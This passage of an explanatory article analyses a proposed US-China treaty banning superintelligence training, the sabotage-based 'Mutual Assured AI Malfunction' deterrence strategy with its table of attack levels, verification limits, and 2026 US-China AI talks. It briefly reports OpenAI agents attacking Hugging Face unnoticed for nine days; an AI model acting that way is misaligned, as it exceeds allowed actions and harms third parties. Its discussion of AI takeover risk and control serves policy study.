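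The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site at short notice because another party suspects it. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would approve them. The council generally has to agree unanimously before it acts. If that rule covered inspections, either country could block a visit to its own secret site. Scher and colleagues take the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes against it within 12 hours.

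Even so, the other side would learn something from a refusal. Under the draft, both countries are expected to keep gathering their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely entirely on the treaty's inspectors.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The cluster limit is meant to make forbidden training impractically slow for anyone outside the registered facilities. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform

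16 × 3.96 × 10^14 = 6.34 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

To reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, they would need

10^24 ÷ (6.34 × 10^15) ≈ 1.58 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues give a shorter time because they assume that the chips reach 50% of their peak and use a less precise number format, which doubles that peak.

| Computation | 16 H100s at 40% | Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
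|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

The limit therefore works fairly well against training a large model from scratch, but much less well against someone with stolen weights. With 16 unregistered chips worth about $500,000, that person could reach the lower limit for further training in six months or less, provided the model fitted in the chips' memory.

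A limit below 16 chips would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues consider even 16 challenging, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because very few private individuals own that many.

### Limits on research

Better training methods would gradually make the cluster limit ineffective, as they would a compute threshold. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the slowest rate discussed earlier, keeping the limit equally effective would require lowering it from 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three.

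Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. For this reason, the draft would restrict research into better AI chips, training spread across many sites, and more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

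This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because people can develop new ideas without a large building. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But AI systems now do some of the research, and inspectors can't interview them in the same way.

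It would also severely restrict academic freedom, because nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the banned category. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the court could rule.

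### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

They acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. But they argue that continuing on the current course is more likely to produce authoritarian rule, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. How convincing this argument is depends on how likely it is that somebody will soon build a superintelligence and manage to control it. Someone who doubts that would see the state definitely gaining power to protect against a danger that might never arise.

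The treaty would also leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing models. A country that openly withdrew could start training on its registered chips at once. With 100,000 of them, it would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in about seven hours and finish the 29-day run before sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they judged the loss of the chips' benefits too great.

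If a country refused to stop, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. It could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think the threat of disruption could work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name is based on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

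The argument starts with a country whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Either way, the threatened country has a strong reason to disable the project. If every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should attempt one.

The paper describes several levels of attack:

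| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code or disabling a data centre's power or cooling |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

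Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think a country couldn't protect itself by putting its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders or hackers could still damage the project.

They think this form of deterrence is already the default. They doubt a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Their approach needs no lengthy negotiations, and it gives a country that fears sabotage a reason to let inspectors in. These are advantages over a treaty that neither government is ready to sign.

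But sabotage may be less effective than it appears. A missile strike, like a police raid, may only delay the project if a checkpoint survives elsewhere. Secretly spoiling the weights could do more lasting damage, because the developer might not know which checkpoints to trust. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might blame an ordinary fault. The attack would then slow the project, but it wouldn't deter anyone who didn't know about it.

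An open attack could start a war. The attacked country might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or other targets. The United Nations Charter also generally forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run isn't an armed attack.

### Can states see each other's progress?

Deterrence also requires each country to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can observe the other well enough. A country might therefore miss a real advance or attack a harmless project.

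The commentary's best example of a missed advance is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Its developers relied partly on better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the example site could complete in just over a day.

The commentary describes a hypothetical false alarm in which China buys large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order an attack. The risk is greater if progress is fast, because waiting for better evidence could mean waiting too long. Each side might also strike first because it expects the other to do so.

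A simple calculation shows how often such an attack could hit the wrong target. Suppose that one of a rival's 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. An intelligence agency has an 80% chance of recognising it, but also a 10% chance of misjudging each of the other 19. On average, it would flag

0.8 dangerous projects and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 harmless ones.

About 70% of the flagged projects would be harmless. These rates are invented, but an agency would need to be far more accurate than this before it could responsibly recommend sabotage. Sabotaging a harmless project, such as a cloud service, could bring two nuclear powers into conflict, while a mistaken inspection would only delay a company.

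Spying can make matters worse. Information about a rival's progress may also help the spying country catch up, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Both countries also have a reason to spread false information about their progress.

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared five months before this criticism and anticipates some of it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone. They also want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project. For the longer term, they suggest using AI inspectors of the kind described earlier.

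They also expect spying to be easy, since a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or the workplace messaging app Slack could expose most companies' projects. This seems plausible for private American companies in 2025, but less so for a secret state programme whose staff can't take phones to work.

The proposal for inspections is the strongest reply, although it makes deterrence depend on much the same access that a treaty would need. The reply about AI inspectors is weaker. AI Frontiers objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive after a rival has passed the critical point.

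### What weapons inspectors have found and missed

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on arms-control precedents, but caution that these show only that countries can carry out such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

Inspectors have generally done best at sites that governments declare. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed.

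Inspectors can miss a secret programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret weapons programme. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, where some of the work was done, but discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The case is also a poor precedent for sabotage, since the attack didn't end Iraq's efforts and may have encouraged it to hide them better.

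North Korea's case shows that finding a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992, IAEA samples pointed to undeclared plutonium, but North Korea refused a special inspection. It later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The convention allows challenge inspections to investigate such suspicions, but no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing or that others will demand one in return.

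Attacks can also interrupt inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. A government that disabled a foreign data centre might similarly lose its best source of information about what remained.

AI is easier to inspect than nuclear or chemical weapons in one important respect, because frontier training currently depends on large numbers of scarce chips. A chemical weapons laboratory, by contrast, can be a small part of an ordinary factory.

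In most other ways, AI is harder to control than nuclear material. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later by wiping surfaces, but the chips may show no trace of a training run once it is over. A country that steals a model's weights can also copy them as often as it likes, which it can't do with plutonium. Inspectors also have less time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, which is roughly how long the example site needs to complete its whole run.

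A treaty on superintelligence would also have to meet a higher standard than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most experts regard that treaty as a success because relatively few countries have nuclear weapons, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them outside it. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence treaty couldn't tolerate even one such exception.

One lesson from arms control is to begin with what inspectors can verify. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. A first AI treaty could cover only very large data centres and leave smaller clusters for later. Scher and colleagues discuss such a staged approach, but warn that it would give countries more time to hide chips.

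### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they are far from an agreement of this kind. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its usual term for AI.

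The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers what might happen if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that it hadn't ordered the attack. The risk of a misunderstanding would be greater if both countries had already threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects.

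The channel would work only if officials knew what had happened. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese power company, American officials might have spent those nine days sincerely denying involvement. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the channel's value would depend on what counted as an incident and who would be at each end.

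Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement concerns only how armed forces use AI, so it does not restrict what anyone may train.

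The two leaders differ on broader rules. At the same summit, Xi called for the countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Some American politicians want much stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

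The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help prepare for a treaty, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on which test results are dangerous. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Neither government has announced anything that would let inspectors from one country into the other's data centres.
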